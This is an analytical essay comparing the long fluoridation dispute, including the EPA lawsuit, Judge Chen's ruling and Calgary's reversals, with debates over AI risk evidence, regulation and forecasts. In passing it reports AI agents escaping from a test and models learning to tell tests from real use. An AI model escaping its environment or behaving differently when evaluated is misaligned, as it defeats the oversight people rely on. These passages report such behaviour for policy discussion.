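Headlines are a poor measure of trust, though, and no published poll surveyed the same people about Anthropic before and after October 9. General opinion polls give only a rough idea of how the summer's disclosures affected the public. Between Pew's poll in February 2026 and AP-NORC's in late September, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, Anthropic published its July and September reports, and OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Yet the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed. This makes a sudden collapse in public opinion unlikely, but the two polls used different wording and were about speed, so they cannot rule out a loss of trust in particular companies.

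The experiments on uncertainty don't settle the question either. Anthropic was admitting that its product had done something wrong, which is likely to lose it more trust than a statistician loses by giving a range for a figure that nobody could know exactly.

Silence has a cost too, if somebody else reveals the incident. Let D be the trust a company loses by disclosing an incident, K the trust it loses if others expose it later, and q the chance that they do. Disclosure costs less trust than silence when:

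D < qK, or q > D ÷ K

If exposure would do five times as much damage as a confession, a company that cares only about its reputation should confess whenever the chance of exposure is above 20%. That chance must be high for anything widely known inside the companies, since more than two dozen people talked to Axios. It was probably much lower for the murder tip, because the only outside trace was in a spam folder. Reputation alone would have given Anthropic little reason to mention the tip, so it deserves more credit for the disclosure, but the 81 days are also harder to explain.

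A fall in trust does not always harm the public. Anyone who had assumed that Anthropic knew what its models were doing on the internet had good reason to trust it less after October 9. Health officials who stayed quiet about fluoride's open questions may have kept some people's trust for years longer than they would have by being candid, and then lost it when those people read the reviews themselves.

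## Review panels, regulators and courts

People who distrust an agency's judgement can ask a court to overrule it. Opponents of fluoridation sued the EPA in 2017 and won in 2024, when a federal judge ruled that water fluoridated at the recommended level posed an unreasonable risk to children. In 2026 an appeals court threw out that ruling without deciding whether fluoridated water is safe. Meanwhile, the EPA is doing its own review of fluoride. International panels have done most of the comparable work on AI.

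### The lawsuit against the EPA

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires the EPA to regulate chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. The EPA used to weigh such a risk against the cost of regulating it, but since 2016 Congress has required it to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*). Citizens can petition the EPA to act on a chemical and sue if it refuses. The judge then decides the question afresh, without having to defer to the EPA, which is unusual in American law.

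In November 2016, five months after the amendment, the campaign groups Food & Water Watch and the Fluoride Action Network, along with several parents, petitioned the EPA to stop the fluoridation of drinking water. The EPA refused in February 2017, and they sued. The rest of the chronology comes from Judge Edward Chen's ruling, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

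Chen held a seven-day trial without a jury in June 2020. The EPA argued that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, partly because they had not done a systematic review, in which researchers search for and grade all the relevant studies by rules they set in advance. The National Toxicology Program was already working on one, but the two sides had agreed not to present it at the trial.

In August 2020 Chen put the case on hold, partly to wait for that review and partly because he doubted that the plaintiffs had the right to sue. He resumed it in October 2022. By then both sides were willing to let him decide on the evidence from the first trial, but he wanted to consider the newer research, so he held a ten-day second trial starting in January 2024. The toxicology programme published its final review that August, and Chen ruled for the plaintiffs on September 24.

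No court had previously ordered the EPA to start writing a rule under this act after the agency had refused a citizens' petition, according to *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, a commentary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Chen left the rule's content to the EPA, which could have chosen anything from a warning label to a ban.

### How Chen reached 0.7 mg/L

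Chen wrote that his finding "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious". The plaintiffs had to prove only that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not, and under the EPA's own method a risk exists whenever people's exposure comes too close to a harmful dose. The test is a ratio:

margin = harmful level ÷ actual level

The EPA normally requires a margin of at least 10, because some people are more sensitive than others. It generally requires another factor of 10, for a total of 100, when the harmful level is the lowest one at which researchers have seen damage, since damage might begin at a lower level.

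Chen tried several harmful levels. The one most favourable to the EPA was 4 mg/L, where hardly anyone at the trial disputed the link with lower IQ:

4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.7

That is below 10, so fluoridated water fails the test even if harm begins only at 4 mg/L. By this route Chen needed no study of water at 0.7 mg/L. The result depends almost entirely on the required margin:

| Required margin | Highest acceptable level if 4 mg/L is harmful | Does water at 0.7 mg/L pass? |
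|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.6 mg/L | Yes |
| 10 | 0.4 mg/L | No |
| 100 | 0.04 mg/L | No |

The 2.5 in the first row is the safety factor the EPA used when it set its legal limit to guard against a different harm, crippling skeletal fluorosis. With a margin of 10, fluoridation would pass only if harm began at 7 mg/L or above. With a margin of 100, the natural water in many places that have never added fluoride would fail. Such margins are a cautious way to regulate an industrial solvent, but they are much harder to apply to a mineral found in nearly all water.

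Chen also used evidence on pregnancy. A pooled analysis had found that 0.28 mg/L of fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine could lower her child's IQ by one point. Among pregnant women in fluoridated American communities, the median was 0.8 mg/L and the 95th percentile was 1.89 mg/L. Chen divided these two figures by 0.28 to get a possible loss of 2.86 to 6.75 points.

That range is probably too high. The figure of 0.28 is the lower confidence limit for the dose that costs a point, which a regulator chooses in order to err on the side of safety, so dividing by it overstates the loss to expect. Chen also accepted that only about half of the fluoride in these women's urine came from fluoridated water. Even on his own figures, the water would account for about 1.4 points at the median:

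(0.8 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.28 ≈ 1.4

After finding a risk, Chen had to decide whether it was unreasonable. He decided that the seriousness of a lower IQ, the number of people exposed and the vulnerability of some of them favoured the plaintiffs. About two million pregnant women and more than 300,000 babies fed only on formula were drinking fluoridated water. The EPA had found other chemicals' risks unreasonable when they affected fewer than 500 people. Chen rated the remaining two factors, confidence in the data and the overall strength of the evidence, as "largely neutral". He was sure that fluoride was linked to lower IQ at some dose, but much less sure what that dose was.

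### Moderate confidence and unreasonable risk

Judge Chen and the toxicology programme answered different questions, and the EPA's current review addresses a third. Newspapers nonetheless often reported Chen's ruling beside the programme's finding, made public a month earlier, as if the judge had confirmed the scientists' conclusion.

| | Toxicology review, 2024 | Chen's ruling, 2024 | EPA assessment, in progress |
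|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do children exposed to more fluoride have lower IQs? | Is exposure too close to a harmful level? | How much can a person swallow every day without likely harm? |
| Answer | Yes above 1.5 mg/L, with "moderate confidence" | Yes at 0.7 mg/L, more likely than not | None yet |
| Benefits for teeth | Left out | Left out | Left out |

The reviewers had "moderate confidence" in a link at higher doses, whereas "unreasonable risk" is a legal judgement about how much safety margin people are entitled to. A scientist can therefore doubt that water at 0.7 mg/L harms anyone and still agree that it fails the legal test. Chen's ruling was not evidence of a new discovery about low doses.

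The bottom row matters most to a town deciding whether to fluoridate. Its voters want to know whether preventing tooth decay is worth the possible harm, and none of the three bodies set out to answer that question.

### What the appeal decided

The Biden administration's EPA appealed in January 2025, days before it left office, and the Trump administration's EPA continued the appeal even though Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was campaigning against fluoridation as health secretary. The agency said it still disagreed with Chen about the science, but it asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling on what it called "more straightforward legal grounds", according to Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling*.

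On May 21, 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that Chen had "commandeered" the case. American courts follow a principle called party presentation, under which the two sides choose the issues and evidence, and the judge decides between them. The appeals judges held that Chen had violated this principle by refusing to rule on the first trial and insisting on a review that neither side had presented. They vacated his decision and told him to rule again "based solely on the first trial record".

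The judges did not consider whether fluoride at 0.7 mg/L is dangerous. Borst (2026) notes in *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* that two of them were Clinton appointees and the third an Obama appointee, so the decision was not obviously partisan. The American Dental Association applauded the outcome in *Court of Appeals Rules EPA Case 'Commandeered' by Lower Court* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Michael Connett, complained to Borst that the judges had ordered Chen "to travel back in time to August 2020". Supporters of fluoridation can fairly say that no court order now calls it an unreasonable risk, though not that a court has found it safe.

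Party presentation is a poor way to find out about fluoride, though it is a sensible rule for most lawsuits because a judge who goes looking for evidence may stop being neutral. In 2020 the EPA faulted the plaintiffs for lacking a systematic review, and its own expert later called the toxicology programme's review high quality. Chen must now decide without that review, and must also ignore the Wisconsin study and everything else published since, including the results that favour fluoridation.

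Bergeson and colleagues, specialists in chemicals law, blame the statute more than the judge. The EPA normally spends 9 to 12 months deciding whether a chemical deserves priority and another three years or more evaluating it. A successful petition skips both steps, so the agency has to write a rule against a risk it never assessed. They want Congress to have successful petitions start that process instead. This would give the EPA a better basis for its rules, but it would also let the agency take another four years after it had already refused to act.

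Chen may never examine the science a third time. The EPA says the only plaintiff whose circumstances gave the group a right to sue lives where the water naturally contains fluoride. If so, a ban on adding fluoride would not help her. The appeals court told Chen to consider that objection.

The plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence he may use on this point. On August 4 they also asked the Supreme Court for more time to decide whether to appeal, in Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan gave them until October 18, according to the docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 26A179* (2026).

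### The EPA's own assessment

The EPA no longer has to write a rule, but it is reassessing fluoride under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, four years ahead of the usual schedule. Dishaw, Austin and colleagues (2026) set out the methods in August in *Protocol for Developing the Fluoride Human Health Toxicity Assessment*. They accept from earlier reviews that fluoride can damage children's teeth and brain development, and will not try to establish either point again. They add that these harms do not necessarily occur at every dose, and that the assessment is meant to find the dose at which they do.

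The EPA's first search produced 268,093 studies. Software and human reviewers narrowed these to 671 studies of dental fluorosis or effects on the brain in people. The EPA's scientists will grade the studies, pick the most informative and calculate a reference dose. The EPA's *Fluoride Toxicity Assessment Protocol* (2026) defines this dose as the amount that is unlikely to harm a person who swallows it daily over a lifetime.

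Toxicologists set a reference dose by estimating the dose at which harm begins and dividing it by an uncertainty factor. The EPA therefore has to choose a factor, the same choice that decided Chen's case. If harm began at a hypothetical 6 milligrams a day, a factor of 3 would give a reference dose of 2 milligrams, and a factor of 10 would give 0.6. Two litres of water fluoridated at 0.7 mg/L contain 1.4 milligrams, which is under the first limit but over the second, even though the evidence is the same. The EPA's expert testified in Chen's court that the agency can use a factor below 10 when it has a good model of how the body handles a chemical. Dishaw and colleagues plan to evaluate such models for fluoride, and their decision could matter as much as any study of IQ.

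The EPA received about 1,000 public comments on an earlier version of the plan. Two water utility associations, AWWA and AMWA (2026), called the decision to leave out fluoride's benefits "inappropriate". The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry asked the agency to separate the evidence by exposure level and prioritize evidence at 1.5 mg/L or less, especially around 0.7 mg/L.

Dishaw and colleagues leave out fluoride's benefits because a toxicity assessment is meant to find a protective dose, and they stress that theirs will not be a full risk assessment. Limiting the scope this way is legitimate, but Kennedy promised in the EPA announcement that the work would give families the foundation for "informed decisions about fluoride in drinking water", and for that families need to know about the benefits as well as the harms. The next step is a draft, which outside scientists and the public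 can criticise before the EPA finalises it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest counterpart in AI to the work of Doull's committee is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Its advisory panel has nominees from about 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the content. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

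The International AI Safety Report summarises research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It doesn't recommend policies, much as Doull's committee declined to judge fluoridation.

Where experts disagree, Bengio's team describes the range of opinion instead of voting on a single answer. The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is more honest than a forced consensus, but readers cannot tell whether half the field or only a handful of experts consider it implausible. Doull's committee was more informative about bone fractures because it reported how many members took each view. Bengio's team could publish similar counts.

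The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than researchers can study its risks. Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may be too late to prevent the damage.

Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous the waiting period is. Let c be the cost of a precaution during that period, L the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that one occurs during the wait which the precaution would have prevented. Waiting is the better choice if:

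pL < c

If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000 times the cost of acting now, waiting a year makes sense only when the chance of catastrophe in that year is below 0.1%. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century might put the chance for the coming year at 0.05%, and could reasonably wait a year for better evidence. Someone who expects AI to match the best human researchers within that year might put it at 1%, and should act now. Two people can agree about the long-run danger but disagree about waiting because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

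Waiting is only useful if it produces better evidence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less informative. Its team, led by Yoshua Bengio, had also found a yearly report too slow, so it published two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and not as their governments' representatives. In February 2026 it approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. Each report is to be presented at a global meeting, and the UN scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The panel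 will have trouble settling disputes in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, because the American government voted against its members.

### Who has to prove what

When a review panel finds the evidence inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A drug company has to show American regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the petitioners had to prove their case against fluoride, but they could do so by showing that the margin between harmful doses and people's actual exposure was too small. In most places, AI developers can train a new model unless somebody else produces a reason to stop them.

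Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that calls for better evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as they were for tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. A very high standard of evidence also favours action on familiar, easily measured risks over new ones. The three researchers still want governments to use evidence, and they want the first AI rules to produce more of it, for instance by making developers register models, submit to outside risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

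A demand for more research does not by itself reveal a motive. The tobacco comparison is a useful warning, but in the fluoridation dispute the people who asked for more studies were mostly opponents of an official programme, and Doull, who did not object to fluoridation, asked for them too. Calling for evidence while blocking the means of getting it is a better sign of bad faith. A developer that considers the evidence of danger too weak, and also refuses to let outsiders test its models, would fit that description.

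Bommasani and colleagues (2025) defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, but their proposals are similar to the other side's. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Both sides would start by using policy to close the gaps in the evidence.

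The philosopher Huw Price (2023) goes further in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*. He thinks fear for their reputations could keep scientists from investigating an unlikely catastrophe, although wrongly dismissing a real one would do far more harm than checking a false alarm. His example is cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear fusion could occur at room temperature. After others failed to reproduce the result, the subject became so disreputable that scientists who kept studying it risked their careers. George Waldbott faced similar pressure when he opposed fluoridation.

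Price makes a strong case for investigating unlikely dangers, but evidence that justifies an investigation may not justify restricting people. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance of extinction from AI because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. In their view, a government that bases burdensome restrictions on such estimates is forcing a guess on citizens who can reasonably reject it. They prefer policies that make sense whether the true risk is high or low.

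Their objection is strongest against expensive rules. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and has only a 1% chance of averting the disaster is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%:

$100 million ÷ (0.01 × $10 trillion) = 0.1%

A pause that costs $500 billion and has a 50% chance of averting it is worth having only if the risk is above 10%:

$500 billion ÷ (0.50 × $10 trillion) = 10%

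These numbers are invented, but they show why it makes little sense to apply one standard of proof to all AI regulation. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% should accept the reporting rule and reject the pause.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models adopt safety protocols and face lawsuits over catastrophic harm. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but thought the bill wasn't based on evidence about how AI was developing. A year later he signed a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

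### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The argument is now about stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would require the leading AI developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

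David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. An established company can welcome strict rules because it can afford to comply and a newcomer can't. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue and 4% for one with $500 million.

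Sacks's charge is plausible for that kind of fixed cost, and lawmakers could address much of it by exempting small developers. The charge fits the waiting period less well. A company three months ahead of its rivals would lose most of its lead by waiting 60 to 90 days, so the rule would hurt the leader most. A company that has fallen behind, or expects to, would gain from the rule, and a foreign developer outside the law's reach would gain the most.

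Pointing to a proposer's motive is also a weak argument when people without that motive have made the same proposal. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who had no frontier model to sell, called for compulsory risk assessments and outside scrutiny more than a year before Amodei's plan. Those parts of the plan would cost little and produce evidence, so they are easy to justify even to someone who thinks Amodei is exaggerating the danger. The power to block training and the compulsory wait need a stronger case, because they could delay useful products as well as dangerous ones.

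A government with the power to block a training run needs a definition of "too risky", and the fluoride case shows how much the wording of the law matters. Congress told the EPA and the courts to ignore costs, and the EPA's customary safety margin of 10 then made fluoridation very hard to defend. An AI law that also left out benefits and demanded a wide margin could block almost any training run. If the law instead required proof of harm, officials might be unable to block any. Without an agreed unit of dose for AI, officials would have to set the margin by judgement, and the companies would challenge it in court.

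The law would also have to let judges consider new evidence. Chen must now decide about fluoride on a record that closed in the summer of 2020. Fluoride has not changed since then, but a judge assessing today's AI on a record from that summer would have evidence about GPT-3, which OpenAI had just introduced, and none about later models.

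## Whether new evidence ends such disputes

Campaigners on both sides of the fluoridation dispute have often told Martin that they expect a crucial study or official finding to make the other side give up within a few years. Martin, who began studying the dispute in the 1980s, thinks they will be disappointed. He writes that new evidence "seldom makes much of a difference" in long controversies, and that the only safe prediction is that nobody will resolve them soon.

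Sociologists say a scientific dispute has reached closure when its participants stop treating the question as open. Martin describes campaigners, who are probably the last people to reach that point. Evidence could change the minds of voters or officials even if it persuaded no campaigners.

### Why one study rarely moves a campaigner

Each leading campaigner Martin interviewed in Australia sided consistently with either supporters or opponents on the benefits, risks and ethics of fluoridation and on who should decide. Supporters wanted governments advised by experts to decide, while opponents wanted the people to decide.

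An opponent with those views has four reasons to vote no, and a study usually addresses one of them. If the Wisconsin study of IQ convinces an opponent that fluoridated water is harmless, the opponent still doubts that it does much for teeth and objects to compulsory treatment. The objection to compulsory treatment is about who should decide, which no study of teeth or brains can settle.

A person's other views also affect how far they trust the study. Take two readers who each think there is a 20% chance that fluoridated water is harmless. A new study finds no harm. An honest study would find none 95% of the time if the water is harmless and 10% of the time if it isn't. A reader who trusts the researchers should now be about 70% sure that it is harmless:

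0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 70%

The other reader thinks there is an 80% chance that these researchers would have reported "no harm" whatever they found. For this reader, the chance of seeing that report is 99% if the water is harmless and 82% if it is harmful, so the report means very little:

0.2 × 0.99 ÷ (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.82) ≈ 23%

Both readers reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs. A better study of fluoride and IQ would hardly help the second reader, who needs a reason to trust the researchers.

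Martin interviewed only leading figures, and someone who thinks fluoridation is effective but unethical is unlikely to lead a campaign for either side. Ordinary voters' views on effectiveness and ethics may be much less closely linked.

Even leading figures sometimes change sides. Hardy Limeback, the Toronto dentist who later sat on Doull's committee, had published papers on fluoridation's benefits and was known as one of its main promoters in Canada. He turned against it in 1998. He later called the evidence that fluoride does more harm than good "overwhelming", so he had apparently changed his mind about both benefits and risks, as one would expect if people's views on the two tend to go together. He changed sides two years before the York review and eight years before Doull's committee reported, so neither can have caused the change. Most dentists had access to the same research and did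 not follow him.

### Calgary stops and starts again

Calgary, a Canadian city of more than a million people, has started, stopped and restarted fluoridation since 1989. According to the City of Calgary, residents voted against fluoridation in 1957, 1961, 1966 and 1971, then in favour in 1989. The city began adding fluoride in 1991, at a target of 1.0 mg/L. In 1998 a panel of five experts recommended 0.7 mg/L, and the city adopted that level in 1999 after 55% of voters had again supported fluoridation. (The second vote was in 1998 according to the historian Aaron Clift, and in 1999 according to CTV News' *Fluoride will return to Calgary water after 13-2 vote by council*.)

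In February 2011 Calgary's council decided to end fluoridation, without asking residents, and it stopped that May. Clift explains the decision in Healthy Debate's *Calgary has won its latest skirmish, but the fluoride battle isn't over* (2025). Opponents had lobbied councillors about safety for years but had never won a majority. Then Hurricane Katrina disrupted North America's fluoride supply in 2005 and revived public interest, and the city's ageing equipment came due for a $20 million replacement that the council did not want to pay for. Clift, who favours fluoridation, mentions no new health finding that might have changed councillors' minds.

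The decision gave researchers a useful comparison, because Edmonton, the other large city in the province, has fluoridated since 1967. McLaren, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *Fluoridation cessation and oral health equity*, report the share of children aged about seven who had ever had decay in their baby teeth:

| City | 2009–10 | 2013–14 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calgary, stopped in 2011 | 52.7% | 56.6% | 64.8% |
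| Edmonton, still fluoridated | No data | 58.7% | 55.1% |

Between the last two surveys the figure rose by 8.2 percentage points in Calgary and fell by 3.6 in Edmonton, so Calgary did worse by:

8.2 + 3.6 = 11.8 points

The published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so chance is a poor explanation.

The evidence has some weaknesses. In the 2018–19 survey 46.7% of the Calgary schools took part, and 43.7% of the pupils in them, which is about a fifth of the children the researchers wanted. The 2009–10 survey had reached 81%. Participation was almost as low in Edmonton, so the comparison between the cities is more trustworthy than Calgary's own before and after. Decay in Calgary had also begun to rise by 2010, before fluoridation stopped, and then rose faster, according to *Comments on recent community water fluoridation studies*. An opponent could add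 that more children in Edmonton had at least two untreated decayed teeth, 21.5% against 18.8%. (Edmonton is somewhat poorer.)

The Calgary results became part of the dispute almost at once. An early study, *Equity in children's dental caries before and after cessation*, had found that inequalities between children with and without dental insurance were clearer in 2013–14 than before fluoridation stopped. Critics focused on another early paper, which left out the 2009–10 survey. McLaren, Patterson and colleagues (2017) explained in their reply, *Fluoridation cessation*, that the paper examined decay on individual tooth surfaces, which the earlier survey had not recorded.

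Juliet Guichon, a professor of law and ethics, led a group of residents who campaigned from 2017 to bring fluoride back. Some councillors, including Gian-Carlo Carra, said that with hindsight they would not have voted to stop fluoridation. The council still would not reverse its decision, so it asked the voters, and 62% of them voted to bring fluoride back in October 2021.

Calgary's council voted 13 to 2 in November 2021 to return fluoride to the city's water. Andre Chabot, who voted against it, had tried to send the matter back to a committee, saying there was new evidence to consider, according to LiveWire Calgary's *Fluoride will be reintroduced to the Calgary water supply* (2021). Fluoridation resumed on June 30, 2025, after the city had spent $28.1 million on equipment, more than the cost of the replacement it had refused to buy in 2011. By then, opponents were seeking an injunction,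 according to ES&E Magazine's *Fluoride returns to Calgary's taps, but court injunction looms*.

Evidence gave Guichon's campaign in Calgary a local example and probably helped persuade councillors like Carra. It may also have persuaded voters, but their support had risen only from 55% to 62% in more than two decades, and they had backed fluoridation in every vote since 1989. The council stopped fluoridation without consulting voters and restarted it after consulting them, but longtime opponents did not give up.

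### Milk, and countries that made up their minds

Opposition to pasteurising milk (heating it to kill germs) faded, while opposition to fluoridation did not. One likely reason is that contaminated milk can make people ill within days, and investigators can often trace an outbreak to a particular dairy. Each outbreak is new evidence that anyone can understand, but the effect of fluoridation is an average difference between groups of children, which nobody can see without a survey.

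People who want raw milk can also still buy it in many places, whereas residents of a fluoridated town have to filter their tap water or buy bottled water to avoid fluoride. Pasteurisation therefore gives its opponents less to object to. These explanations are plausible but untested, and some people still campaign for raw milk.

Most governments settled their policy on fluoridation without waiting for scientists to agree. Martin wrote to health departments or embassies of dozens of countries and found that only a few had fully adopted fluoridation. Besides Singapore, these were mostly English-speaking countries: Australia, Ireland, New Zealand, the United States and Canada. Even in Canada, only about 39% of people have fluoridated water, according to McLaren and colleagues. The Netherlands once supplied fluoridated water to half its population but later stopped entirely.

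Martin found that supporters of fluoridation ignored these differences instead of trying to explain them. He guesses that dentists and doctors in most English-speaking countries were more independent of the state and so could push harder for fluoridation. Britain fits this idea quite well, since its dentists depend more on government money and only a tenth of its people have fluoridated water. But Martin admits that he is speculating and that nobody has investigated the question.

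Dutch parents do not need an opinion on fluoride and IQ, because their government has already decided against fluoridating the water. Countries could likewise settle on different AI policies while researchers still disagree about the danger.

### Forecasters who changed their minds about AI

Claims about what AI will be able to do are easier to test than most claims about fluoride, because they often come with a date. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated progress, even though he had written a long article in 2025 arguing that very advanced AI might arrive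 by 2030.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. It became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. By July they thought it was about 75%.

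In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised the group's forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of the coding tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months, not every five and a half as he had previously estimated. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed.

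METR estimated on November 5 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They were forecasting when AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously made the earliest forecast, a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

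The METR report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

That is a much bigger response to one piece of evidence than Martin would expect from a fluoride campaigner, and it may have been too big. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and its best evidence was mostly redacted. People also find it easier to return to a prediction that made them famous than to abandon one, although the group had moved away from 2027 when progress looked slower.

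Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, changed his position. He had argued for a year and a half that AI models were held back by their inability to learn on the job as people do. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected it by 2030. AI's rapid success in mathematics impressed him most, including the solution of one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He also cited METR's report and Anthropic's figures on the share of its AI research led by its model Claude, which had risen from under 1% in February to over 26% in August.

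In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rejects the idea that today's models can do all white-collar work. But he changed his mind about AI research because, like much of mathematics, it consists largely of well-defined problems with checkable answers.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, changed his forecast by less. For years he had given roughly even odds of human-level AI by about 2028. On November 25 he gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a basic form of human-level AI, before 2028.

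Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same events as Kokotajlo but expects AI to take longer to surpass human experts. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will trigger an explosion of progress and surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research more productive on a fixed supply of computer chips.

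By 2029 somebody will be able to see what happened, but the answer will tell an onlooker less than one might hope. Take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%. If the explosion comes, his forecast will have been 2.5 times as good as Erdil's, and if it doesn't, Erdil's will have been 1.6 times as good:

0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5

0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6

Someone who had trusted both men equally should then be 71% confident in Kokotajlo's view in the first case, or 62% confident in Erdil's in the second. Many such forecasts together would be much more informative than one.

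### Whether views on danger moved too

Someone can come to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more afraid of it. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public arguments about AI by their position on whether it is good or bad, how effective it is and where it is heading. Enthusiasts and pessimists can agree that AI is extremely powerful, so a new mathematical proof by AI is consistent with both views. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how AI systems far more capable than people would treat people, and about whether it is relevant that today's models mostly seem nice. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic works doesn't bear on either question.

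The views of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are a good test of whether sceptics of the danger have changed their position. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, describing it as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity had, because people and organisations change slowly. They rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and thought people could keep AI under control without drastic policies. They conceded that AI might improve itself without limit, but thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely.

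In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that would study, among other things, how close AI is to automating AI research. They now write that they "take RSI [recursive self-improvement] seriously" and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they still think human institutions will set the pace of change, and still want society to rely mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

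They changed what they consider worth measuring, but their view of the danger and what to do about it stayed much the same. New evidence also supports their view, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. The comparison is imperfect because Rishi Bommasani was not an author of the first essay.

Campaigners for and against fluoridation almost never agreed on policy while they disagreed about the facts, but some people on opposing sides of the AI dispute already have. In November 2025, before most of the year's surprises, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) set out policies that its co-authors from both camps could all support. They wanted developers to be more open and accept independent audits, and governments to keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself or improving itself unmonitored.

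*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025, suggests why agreement may be easier. The study used language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the premises on which each pair differed.

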